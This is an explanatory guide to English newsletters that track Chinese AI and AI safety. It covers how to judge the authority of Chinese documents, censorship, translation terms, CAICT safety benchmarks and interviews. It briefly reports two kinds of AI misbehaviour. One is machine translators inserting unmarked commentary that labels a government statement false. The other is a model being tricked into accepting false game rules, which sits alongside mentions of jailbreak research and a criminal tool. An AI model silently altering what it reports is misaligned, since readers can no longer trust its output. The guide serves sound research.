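# Following Chinese AI and AI safety through English-language newsletters

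## The four newsletters and the Chinese sources behind them

Chinese regulators, companies and scholars publish most of their writing on artificial intelligence only in Chinese. Researchers abroad who study AI safety (how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) or AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer the technology) often follow that writing through a few English-language newsletters. The main ones are ChinAI, ChinaTalk, Recode China AI and AI Safety in China. All four are on Substack, an email newsletter platform, but they offer different kinds of evidence.

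Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, has written ChinAI since 2018. It consists mostly of translations, with Ding's comments. Ding calls the schedule "(sometimes) weekly", but the archive shows only one missed week between early March and early June 2026. Everyone gets the same issues whether or not they pay, and readers who can afford a subscription keep the newsletter going for the rest.

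ChinaTalk is a bigger operation and calls itself "a hybrid think tank and media outlet". Jordan Schneider, who previously worked at the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater, founded it and edits it with a small staff in the United States. It published more than 150 newsletter editions in 2025, its eighth year, according to its *Our Year in Review* (2025). It relies mainly on interviews, reporting and analysis. Subscribers, advertisers, sponsors and grant-makers have funded it, and one past grant came from Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with the Chinese companies ChinaTalk covers.

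Tony Peng, a former AI reporter and former head of global communications at the Chinese search company Baidu, writes Recode China AI alone. He covers models and the companies that make them, and occasionally translates an interview. Reletter's *Recode China AI*, a directory entry from early 2026, lists 187 issues, some free and some for paying subscribers, and gives the frequency as weekly. Peng often publishes less than that. In 2025 he published four issues in February, one in April and none in May.

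AI Safety in China is published by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that advises on AI safety. Concordia AI also sits on a working group of the standards committee whose output it reports. The newsletter covers policy and research on AI risks, particularly extreme ones. *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) says that no government or political group funds Concordia AI, but doesn't say who does. Concordia AI planned an issue every two weeks but fell behind. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) attributes a delay to other work and gives a plan to return to a monthly schedule. By autumn 2026 the newsletter was again appearing roughly every two weeks, with four briefs by Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad published between 10 September and 29 October.

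### Where the Chinese material comes from

Much of the Chinese source material first appears on WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China also use to read the news. Media outlets, companies, agencies and individuals run Official Accounts, publishing channels inside the app that work much like newsletters. ChinaTalk's staff write in *The WeChat AI Field Guide* that much of their coverage relies on WeChat. Pearls and Irritations' *Why every China watcher must be on WeChat* argues that Chinese organisations now often post announcements there first, and some of them nowhere else. The essay is advocacy, but it also points out that Google, Bing and even China's own Baidu do not normally index WeChat articles, so someone checking a claim can find nothing on the open web even though the document exists.

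For news, the ChinaTalk guide recommends Synced (机器之心), which follows machine-learning research closely, and QbitAI (量子位), which is easier to read. It also lists AI Era (新智元), which does little original reporting and repackages a good deal of Western tech news. Among business outlets, 36Kr (36氪), which the guide compares to the American site TechCrunch, produces some of the best original reporting on the technology business, and LatePost (晚点) is known for founder interviews and inside scoops. Alibaba and Tencent each run a research institute with its own account. Alibaba's covers AI safety and governance, among other topics, and ChinaTalk advises readers to keep its ownership in mind.

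In July 2026, one issue of ChinAI previewed ten articles as candidates for translation. Eight came from media outlets, online platforms and self-media, the Chinese term for independent writers and small outlets that publish on platforms such as WeChat. One came from a software developers' community, and one came from a state body, which had published a set of test results rather than a rule. Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* includes government departments in its general description of the newsletter's sources, but a typical issue is not a digest of Chinese policy.

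That state body was CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Two other official bodies come up often in the field the four newsletters cover. The CAC, or Cyberspace Administration of China, is the main regulator of online content and public generative AI services, and TC260 is the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including those on AI safety. Translators of their documents have to choose between "safety" and "security", because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. The word appears in the Chinese titles of both TC260's best-known policy paper, translated as the "AI Safety Governance Framework", and the national standard for generative AI services, which sets "basic security requirements".

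### How much authority a document carries

In an English summary, a binding rule can appear next to a professor's article with little to distinguish them. The kinds of text below run from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, revised to include provisions on AI |
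| Departmental regulation | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC, often jointly | Rule on AI companions, April 2026 |
| Standard | The Standardization Administration of China, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
| Official framework | TC260 and similar bodies | AI Safety Governance Framework, version 3.0 of 2026 |
| Think-tank or research report | CAICT, university institutes, also TC260 itself | CAICT's 2023 report on governing large models |
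| Expert draft (a law or rule that scholars propose) | Groups of legal scholars, with no official standing | Three proposals for an AI Law |
| Opinion article | Individual authors, sometimes in state media | Articles of April 2026 against a single AI law |

Chinese lawyers think the difference between the upper legal levels matters in practice. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview on plans for AI legislation, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) recommends moving the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment from departmental regulations to a higher legal level. Zhi argues that the rules would then carry more authority and regulators could enforce them better.

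The name of the issuing body does not show whether a document is binding. TC260 drafts standards, but it also publishes frameworks and research. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. It is good evidence of what the committee intends to work on, but it imposes nothing on companies, so it would be wrong to cite it with the phrase "TC260 requires".

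Drafts and final versions also differ, sometimes on points that matter to a researcher. The CAC's December 2025 draft rule on AI companions required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user had suicidal thoughts. In the final text, the CAC and four other agencies replaced this with a softer duty to take "necessary intervention measures", as Concordia AI noted. They also banned virtual partner services for minors.

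The table shows what binds whom, but it is a poor guide to what officials will spend their time on, because a document with low legal rank can still carry political weight. For example, in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "opinion" on spreading AI through the whole economy. The opinion is neither a law nor a regulation, but ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) treats it as a landmark, which is reasonable given who issued it.

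### The AI Laws that scholars wrote

China has no AI Law, and the most persistent confusion about authority has been over drafts of one. In June 2023 the State Council put such a law on its annual legislative plan. Two months later a research office at CASS published its own model law. A second group, under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, followed in March 2024, and a third, at Nanjing University, in April 2026. The Nanjing text is much shorter than the others, at 13 pages compared with about 30 each, because its drafters want a brief "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations.

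These are detailed, article-by-article texts that look like legislation. The CASS draft would have created a National AI Office and required permits for the riskiest AI research and products. One condition for a permit was preventing loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside human direction and beyond correction. Someone who mistook the draft for policy would have reported in 2023 that China was about to require permits for dangerous AI research. Concordia AI explained that non-governmental experts had written the draft and that a government body would write the actual law. It added in a footnote that CASS, though prominent, was not generally thought to be a key influence on AI policy. But the item's heading was "First preview of China's AI Law released", which was likely to reach more people than the footnote.

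The English version of the second draft is more misleading. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* and introduced it as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". The Chinese subtitle, 学者建议稿, means a draft proposed by scholars. CSET's subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", sounds like a government draft sent to scholars for comment. AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), mentions the scholars in its title but lists the text as "proposed" and not yet enacted, which is accurate but would also be true of a bill before parliament.

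Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, are clearer. They call the two drafts then in circulation unofficial expert proposals, and point out that the legislature's latest plan did not include drafting an AI Law in 2025. (Wagner also writes for AI Safety in China. The circle of people who explain Chinese AI policy in English is small, and two English accounts that agree are not always independent.)

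Concordia AI reported that two state media articles in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law. But on 11 May the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The same day, the legislature's Standing Committee listed AI among projects for research and drafting, to be taken up as circumstances allow. In the Legal Daily interview two months later, Zhi still favoured rules for separate fields first and a unified law once the time was right. An English version is available in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). China still had no national AI law as of early November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports a new official promise to speed up the legislation.

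Expert drafts are still useful because they show what Chinese legal scholars worry about and which regulatory tools they consider workable. Some of the drafters may also later advise the people who write the law.

### What public Chinese sources withhold

Even a correctly ranked document appears only because somebody allowed it to. *Service-Level Censorship*, by Jessica Batke of the online magazine ChinaFile and the computer scientist Laura Edelson, describes how this works on Chinese platforms. The law makes companies liable for illegal content but defines it vaguely, and the authorities do not hand out a full list of banned words. Each company therefore draws up its own list and, when in doubt, tends to delete too much. Many platforms no longer tell users when they remove or hide something. Official cremation statistics also began disappearing from government websites in mid-2023, after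 they had shown a jump in deaths at the end of the zero-COVID policy.

Not every gap, however, is a state decision. Batke and Edelson cite research by Blake Miller which found that platforms sometimes disobey instructions because lively content keeps users. They also cite work by Miller and Mary Gallagher which found that a user's influence mattered more than subject matter when companies chose whom to report to the authorities. If that holds for writing on AI, the large accounts that foreign newsletters rely on are probably more cautious than smaller ones.

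The clearest example in the AI field is 36Kr's much shortened Chinese translation of a ChinaTalk article by Zilan Qian on why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese companies build AI boyfriends. Qian compared the two versions and listed the differences in ChinaTalk's WeChat guide. The translation cut the whole section on the Chinese government's motives, including its worry about low birth rates and its past use of the label "leftover women" for unmarried women. It still mentioned the stigma, but not who had created it. It also dropped a comparison of American and Chinese regulatory concerns, and a discussion of the Chinese companion app Talkie as a possible national security threat to the United States. It reduced the details on how companies make money from sexual content to little more than a thesis sentence, and changed "Great Firewall", the common name for China's internet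 border controls, to "Great Wall".

Qian guesses that some of the cuts were political and the rest were for length. The regulatory comparison may have been cut simply to make room for the translators' introduction. Outsiders can't separate the motives. For a governance researcher the effect is much the same, because the version 36Kr's readers got covered the market but left out most of the discussion of the state.

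Other information is never published. Wagner and colleagues found no systematic analysis of Chinese funding for AI safety. The government publishes no official figures for its large long-term research programmes, one of which is devoted to AI, though estimates put each at around 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion). Wagner and colleagues suspect that AI companies spend more on safety than the small public grants they could find, but could not confirm it. Published rules also don't show how well they are enforced. The CAC's requirement to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and by December ChinaTalk judged enforcement "uneven at best", with unlabelled AI text and video appearing almost daily on WeChat and the social app Xiaohongshu.

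Every newsletter that works from public texts inherits these gaps, however good the translation. In November 2024 ChinaTalk translated a 36Kr interview with Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, and the translation became one of the few English sources on his thinking. Qian could see what 36Kr had taken out because the full English original was online, but when 36Kr conducts and edits an interview itself, the published version is usually the only one available.

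## Translated Chinese texts in ChinAI

ChinAI stays closer to the Chinese texts than the other three newsletters do. Its premise, which Ding still prints in the podcast edition's description, is that Chinese people know the most about many questions concerning AI in China and are already sharing what they know in Chinese. Foreign correspondents and China specialists can add reporting and background, but Ding would rather let English speakers read what Chinese engineers, investors and think-tank researchers write for one another.

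Ding explained the reasoning in 2019 in a list of lessons from the newsletter. The technology site TechNode republished the list. The first lesson was about what Ding called a language asymmetry. When DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, or a Western group published a report on malicious uses of AI, Chinese outlets translated and analysed it within a day or two. China's science and technology media were growing fast, and fierce competition rewarded quick coverage. Little Chinese writing was translated into English.

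Chinese researchers still draw on work from abroad. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from early 2026, Ding went through a CAICT report that cites Stanford's AI Index, an international list of the ten worst vulnerabilities in language models, and a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). For Western readers of Chinese work, access may be only part of the problem. The Loop's *Lost in translation* argues that Western governments were late to notice China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, although it had been evident in Chinese sources long before.

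Ding's second lesson, which has aged less well, was that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI, partly because few of them looked at the technical work inside the companies. His main evidence was an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li found that Tencent's departments treated customer data as their private property. For instance, the department responsible for WeChat's advertising algorithms had no access to the WeChat team's data. As a result, Tencent's profiles of its users were still very imprecise. Li also found that few of its engineers worked only on improving algorithms.

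That account describes 2018. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) when it was released in June. But some claims about Chinese AI can still be inflated. That summer, in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding rejected reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan had done so, training a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 chips. Readers who believed the earlier rumours would not have realised that this was a first.

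In another of the 2019 lessons, one that matters more for AI safety, Ding objected to the idea that Chinese people don't care about the ethics of AI, and gave examples that few English speakers were likely to have come across. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had written a long essay on near- and long-term AI safety. Zhihua Zhou, who leads a well-known laboratory at Nanjing University, had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI (roughly, machines with human-level minds) even if it is possible.

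### How an issue is made

Ding occasionally lets readers choose the next translation. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, issue #326, is a typical ballot. Published at the end of summer 2025, it previews ten Chinese articles from the previous week or so in a few sentences each. Every title links to the Chinese original, and a line underneath describes the outlet. Readers vote by email or in the comments, and paying subscribers' votes count slightly more. The winner becomes the following week's feature. Ding or an outside contributor translates it and puts the English text in a public Google document, and the newsletter gives the context and main points.

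Ding held six of these votes in the forty issues from #326 to #365, so readers picked roughly one feature in seven and Ding picked the rest.

Seven of the ten candidates in #326 came from media outlets, two from CAICT and one from a research centre on privacy. The CAICT documents covered data labelling and dataset building. The list did not include the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy, issued days earlier, but it did include an article by Synced explaining the plan. No candidate dealt with safety testing. The closest were an article on a bug that made a DeepSeek model insert the character 极 ("extreme") at random, and a field test of facial recognition at tourist sites.

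This way of choosing favours recent, self-contained articles from outlets that Ding already reads. These articles are often very good on how companies work and what their employees complain about. Laws, standards and technical papers appear less often, and a document whose importance becomes clear six months after publication is included only if Ding goes back to it. Most candidates that aren't selected remain untranslated.

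The voters are English-speaking subscribers, so their votes don't measure a text's influence in Beijing. The biggest winner in almost 20 rounds was an editorial in the Beijing Cultural Review, which contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's supposedly human-centred approach. Marianne Lu, a fellow at the American think tank RAND, translated and analysed it for ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* in April 2025. Ding introduced it by calling some of its comparisons overly crude, but justified running it because the journal is an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals. Someone who read the translation without that introduction could easily mistake it for an official position.

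Readers don't always choose polemics. In the vote before the issue on CAICT's governance report, they overwhelmingly chose the report, although Ding was hoping for an article called "The People who Resist AI". But long official documents are a lot of work for a newsletter written mostly by one person. Ding translated only the first half of the report and asked in a footnote for help with the full version.

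Ding defended this pace in 2022, when ChinAI passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom just over 180 paid. Ding argued briefly in the newsletter for "slow news" and for subjects that don't attract a crowd. Ding added that newsletters with a single dominant voice, a description that fits ChinAI, can do harm if they get too big.

### The safety benchmarks

Safety researchers probably get most from ChinAI when Ding returns to an old subject. In *Abandoned?*, published in June 2025, Ding checked what had become of three Chinese safety benchmarks, or sets of tests for comparing models. SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group, had launched one in September 2023, but its project page showed no update since January 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had released Flames, a test of how well a model's values match people's, in November 2023 and had last updated its page that December. Only CAICT was still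 publishing results, once a quarter, so counting launches would have overstated the number of active programmes.

CAICT's tests also seemed to be getting narrower. The first round, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", both fairly close to the worry about loss of control. The results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Ding noted that the scan might have missed something.

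In March 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding withdrew the point about narrowing, because CAICT had also been running detailed tests on models that write code. The mistake had stood for nine months, and Ding had repeated it in the issue on the governance report. This is fairly sobering, since Ding is a specialist who reads Chinese and was watching the right organisation. To Ding's credit, the correction is easy to find and gives the number of the faulty issue.

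In the overlooked tests of July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It put two in its high-risk class, nine in medium, three in low and one in a class called "controllable risk". Researchers can conclude that a state think tank found serious problems in leading Chinese models and was willing to publish that finding. But CAICT left most of its reported results anonymous, so researchers can't use the ratings to tell whether DeepSeek's models are safer than Alibaba's.

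Some of the other figures in that issue are hard to interpret. CAICT reported a 200% surge in harmful output from one unnamed Chinese model when testers tried to provoke it. The rate therefore tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would be a different finding from a rise from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found "sensitive categories" in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 and called this a new type of content security risk. In China, content security can cover politically unwelcome speech as well as, say, instructions for making a weapon, so the 6% does not measure danger as most Western safety researchers would define it.

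CAICT's programme is partly a service to industry. Companies register their models for testing and receive certificates, which may affect who takes part. Still, the programme has kept up with the technology. The summer 2026 ballot included CAICT's results for AI agents. It found that their content security was generally under control, apart from some hallucination, but that they had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas.

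Someone who read only ChinAI would have had an incomplete account even of this one programme. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark. AI Safety in China described it as the most comprehensive overhaul so far and said it added frontier risks, the gravest dangers from the most advanced models. Ding's issue on CAICT's evaluations five weeks later doesn't mention the new version.

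### Three terms that change a claim

Ding usually translates *anquan* as "safety/security". This is clumsy, but it stops readers from assuming that the Chinese author chose between the two. Other translators pick one of the two words. Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases' Research Report* (2026) uses AI "security" to describe the subject of what appears to be the same governance report. In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI describes CAICT's November 2025 report, the one with the coding tests, as being about "AI safety".

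The choice between "security" and "safety" affects what CAICT's coding tests seem to show. An English reader will probably associate "security" with hackers and vulnerable software, but "safety" may suggest a model that causes harm by itself, and the reader may then list the tests as evidence that Chinese institutions share Western concerns about advanced AI. Neither reading is reliable without checking the test questions. Counts of Chinese "AI safety" documents also depend partly on who translated them.

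*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", causes more trouble because it looks like a plain reference to keeping AI under human control. It sometimes has that meaning, as when Zhao Zetong, writing for a Tsinghua University institute, describes China's network of AI safety institutions as working towards AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". But a timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, by the German think tank MERICS, records that in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Xi was responding to export controls by the United States and its allies, and China wanted control over its supply of chips and software so that no foreign government could cut it off. A researcher who searched speeches for "controllable" and filed the results under loss of control would count this call for industrial self-reliance as a safety statement. The word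 has a third use in CAICT's ratings, where it names what appears to be the mildest risk class.

The third term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", and the full phrase is the standard Chinese equivalent of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chinese writers also use it more loosely for general-purpose systems such as today's large language models. If a city government publishes a plan to promote 通用人工智能, putting "AGI" in the English title makes the plan look like evidence that Chinese officials are racing towards human-level machines, while "general-purpose AI" makes it look like a subsidy for products that companies already sell. The rest of the plan normally shows which translation is more accurate. If the money goes to data centres, datasets and pilot projects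 in hospitals, "general-purpose AI" is the better translation, whatever the drafters hope for in the long run.

### Machine translation

Anyone can now use a language model to get a readable English version of a Chinese document in seconds, so a researcher might wonder whether a translation newsletter is still necessary. Ding addressed this question in early 2024 in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, which features a professional translator's essay from the Chinese edition of the Financial Times. The translator works from English into Chinese, but the essay's main example applies in both directions.

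In an online argument about whether growing up with two languages delays speech, someone posted a study's abstract, which said there was "limited evidence to suggest" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly. They took this to mean that there was some evidence, though not much, and that the delay was therefore real. Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated the phrase into Chinese as roughly "evidence with some limits". Each word was right and the sentence read smoothly, but the translator explained that in an academic abstract the phrase means the evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. Both translations therefore made a finding against the claim read as weak support for it.

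Chinese policy documents are full of stock phrases of this kind, whose force depends on convention. The best direct evidence on how language models handle them is *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation*, published by He and Ghassemiazghandi in December 2025. They asked three experienced translators to rate ChatGPT's English translations of 100 passages from the Chinese government's 2023 work report, its annual statement of achievements and plans. On a six-point scale, fluency and coherence averaged 5.53, but cultural and ideological accuracy averaged 4.43, largely because ChatGPT replaced specific political terms with generic ones. A reader who knows no Chinese can judge the fluency and will tend to assume the accuracy is just as good.

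He and Ghassemiazghandi also calculated BLEU scores, which measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. The scores were low, between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale that runs to 1. But the only reference was the government's own English text, and a good translation can use different words, so the scores are weaker evidence of quality than the translators' ratings.

Any version of ChatGPT in that study is at least a year old by now, and its successors are probably better. On general texts, machine translation may already be better than human translation. *REBEAL* (2026), a paper from November, examines the human reference translations that researchers use to judge systems in the field's main annual contest, which includes Chinese to English. It concludes that the human versions are no longer the best available and that automatic scoring methods don't detect this.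 That makes machine translation a sensible first step for almost any Chinese document, though a model may still not recognise that "controllable" in a particular speech is about chips.

Language models can also insert their own comments into translations of government statements, usually without marking them, as GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode Values* describes. In its example, the English translation of a Russian statement about the war in Ukraine includes an extra sentence calling the statement false. An analyst who searched the translations would then find Moscow apparently admitting to a lie. A model might do the same to a Chinese statement on Taiwan or Xinjiang. A researcher can reduce the risk by asking the model to print the Chinese after each key term and then checking that every English sentence has a counterpart in the original.

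Readers of English newsletters may rely on AI without having chosen to. Peng (2026) tells subscribers in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that an AI agent mostly compiles and drafts Recode China AI's weekly digest, which Peng then edits and fact-checks. About half of the 132 stories tracked for that issue were in Chinese.

### How much the original settles

Ding's bet implies that people who read the original Chinese will make fewer mistakes. There is good evidence for this when the only alternative is an official translation. *What's Lost in Translation?*, by the political scientist Sabine Mokry in China Focus, compares passages from 91 Chinese speeches and foreign policy documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with the government's own English versions. Some differences were minor, but Mokry also found critical ones in a wide range of statements. Lack of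 skill is an unlikely explanation, because highly trained civil servants at the foreign ministry translate such statements. An English text on a Chinese government website is therefore somewhat better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to read than of what it told its own officials.

A good translator also catches errors in the original. CAICT's governance report says that DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting false rules in a game of Chinese chess. Ding thought it was ordinary chess and pointed to a YouTube video of the match. The report also warns that open-source software makes misuse easier, citing KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that users can install in under five minutes. Ding linked to an analysis that found the tool technically underwhelming.

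Reading Chinese settles much less about political intentions. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* reports on a study in which RAND analysts accused several influential American China specialists of giving Beijing's terminology a more aggressive meaning than it has. All of the specialists were proficient in Mandarin and had worked from Chinese sources. The analysts complained that such experts "sometimes rely on a narrow subset of sources" and take them out of context. The accusation may be unfair to some of the specialists. But if the analysts are right about the cause, the solution is to read widely around a text, and ChinAI offers only about one translated text a week.

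## Reporting and interviews in ChinaTalk and Recode China AI

A translated document shows what a Chinese company or ministry was willing to publish, but it often leaves out the reasons. Interviews and reporting in ChinaTalk and Recode China AI can explain why a company gives its models away, or show what a start-up pays to satisfy the regulator. This evidence is patchier because guests decide what to reveal, and the few Chinese AI employees who appear on American podcasts are probably not typical of the industry.

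ChinaTalk ended 2025 with 65,000 newsletter subscribers, 60% more than a year earlier. It says its 150-plus editions that year centred on Chinese AI labs, policy and applications. It accepts only unrestricted funding, so donors can't tie their money to a particular project. Schneider's reason is that funders otherwise expect long reports, which no longer matter by the time they're finished. The policy has kept the staff small. It also stops donors from ordering articles, though an editor may still hesitate to annoy someone who could give again.

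### The Z.ai interview

ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* (2025) is a podcast interview with Zixuan Li, who directs product and generative AI strategy at Z.ai. The interviewers were Schneider, ChinaTalk analyst Irene Zhang, and Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the American research institute Ai2. Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* reposts the episode with a transcript.

When Schneider asked why so many Chinese companies release open-weight models, Li first talked about contributing to research, then gave a more commercial explanation. Many American companies won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers, but they may download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but it concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from services around it. Fame in America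 also helps in China, because Chinese tech media follow what well-known Americans in AI recommend, and Chinese corporate customers notice.

A company that opens its models for marketing reasons may close them when the market changes. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a review of the model DeepSeek released that April, describes a recent trend away from open source among Chinese labs.

Schneider also asked Li about a safety problem, people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Li had read OpenAI's latest post on it, but didn't think Z.ai's models were good enough yet for it to be a priority: "We need to chase first." Li added that safeguards built for one model would be out of date in the next, because models' behaviour changes so much between versions. Li was familiar with AI safety, having studied AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at MIT.

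Lambert later asked how long Z.ai waits between finishing a model's training and releasing it. Li said several hours, with some evaluation in between. Lambert replied "I love it", and nobody asked whether the evaluation included tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, from early 2026, mentions that Z.ai has said publicly that it uses services from the internet company NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. Both accounts could be true if, for example, NetEase tests unfinished versions, but a researcher would have to ask Z.ai to find out.

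Li also had a commercial interest in presenting Z.ai well. Li's job includes overseas partnerships, about half of Z.ai's overseas revenue came from the United States, and the company was close to a stock market listing. Li has also appeared on Manifold's *The Global AI Race*, AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu* and High Capacity's *Z.ai* (2026), so the same account on all four podcasts would still come from one person.

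Cognitive Revolution's transcript also contains errors. It renders Zhipu as "Drupu" and Li's answer about where Z.ai trains its models as "all the framing is going out here". Li almost certainly meant that the training happens in China, as one of Schneider's later questions confirms. The recording is a safer source for quoting sensitive answers.

### Posing as a start-up

The research for *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* was closer to undercover reporting. Companies must file generative AI services with the CAC if the services could influence public opinion. A filing includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Alibaba can easily handle this, but ChinaTalk's reporter wondered how a five-person company would.

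The reporter contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, posing as a student start-up from Peking University that had adapted one of Alibaba's models. The first sellers broke off contact when the reporter couldn't answer their technical questions. The reporter wrote a better cover story with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and sellers then quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI filing. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the CAC to take about four months to review them, and offered a full refund if the CAC rejected the filing.

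A researcher who read only the CAC's rules would learn none of this. But the reporter apparently didn't buy anything, so the article can't show whether these sellers get companies approved or what customers end up paying. The sellers also gain from making the process look frightening. One warned that the paperwork in some industries could exceed 500 pages.

The article acknowledges some of its other gaps. RealAI, one of the more established firms selling safety services, refused to tell the reporter how many customers it had. A competitor, BotSmart, put the Chinese AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024, a figure the reporter considers inflated. The article's opening also wrongly says that more than 6,000 companies have been approved. The 6,000 are filings, as the article says further down, and Alibaba alone accounts for 67 of them.

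The reporter concludes that much of what counts as AI safety in China is closer to ideological compliance, and that regulators have paid little attention to weapons risks or to models that pursue the wrong goals. This is one person's judgement, but the keyword lists and test questions in the filing process support it.

### The debate over an AGI race

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, is a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. One anonymous author wrote both parts, and the piece contains no interviews. The evidence consists of speeches, policy documents, investment figures and remarks by company founders. Readers can look up most of it, so the anonymity matters less than it would for inside information.

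On policy, the Believer points to a spring 2023 Politburo meeting that called for developing 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Skeptic replies that an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, soon explained the phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task. When the industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects, the data centres it described needed only 1,024 chips each.

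The Believer cites a Bank of China plan to put 1 trillion yuan into AI over five years. The Skeptic calculates that this is $28 billion a year, spread over everything from chips to robots, while the American Stargate project intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing. The Believer has better evidence from the companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had said, "Our destination is AGI", and several other founders had made similar statements.

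The author finds the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. The author also criticises the question for treating China as one actor, when some founders dream of AGI and officials mostly want practical applications.

The policy evidence is fairly convincing. The spending comparisons are weaker. The author set out to judge only what China intends, and a country with less capital and fewer advanced chips will spend less whatever its intentions. The Believer makes this point about chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of which were underused. This suggests that nobody with enough money was determined to build a giant cluster.

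Some of the facts have changed since. DeepSeek had no outside investors then, but Peng reported that it raised more than $12 billion in 2026. The author said the Skeptic's case would be weaker if the government or big investors concentrated resources while changing their tone in public. Schneider still held a similar view in 2026, arguing on a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast that the Chinese still see AI as a normal technology. This is not independent confirmation, since Schneider edits the newsletter that published the debate.

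### Peng's methods and background

Peng relies less on access to people than ChinaTalk does. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move* (2026), a forecast of what V4 would look like, draws on DeepSeek's research papers, changes to its public code and other outlets' reporting. Peng wrote it for another newsletter, AI Supremacy, and then updated it.

It is most useful to readers without a technical background for explaining how DeepSeek copes with limited computing power. Peng's answer is "sparsity", which means using only a small part of the model at each step. DeepSeek's V3, for example, had 256 specialised components called experts but sent each token (a word or part of a word) to only eight of them. Later models applied the same idea to attention, the mechanism that relates each token to all the others.

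Peng's article mistakenly describes the computation required for attention as growing exponentially with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, correctly describes the growth as quadratic, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. The article's general argument still holds, but a researcher should take technical details from the papers themselves.

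Peng's earlier jobs as a reporter and as Baidu's head of global communications help with this kind of work, because Peng knows how to check a story and how Chinese tech companies present themselves to foreigners. The Baidu job also creates a possible conflict of interest, since Baidu competes with most of the companies Peng writes about and Peng may still have friends or shares there. Readers of an older article on Baidu or a rival can check whether Peng still worked for Baidu at the time.

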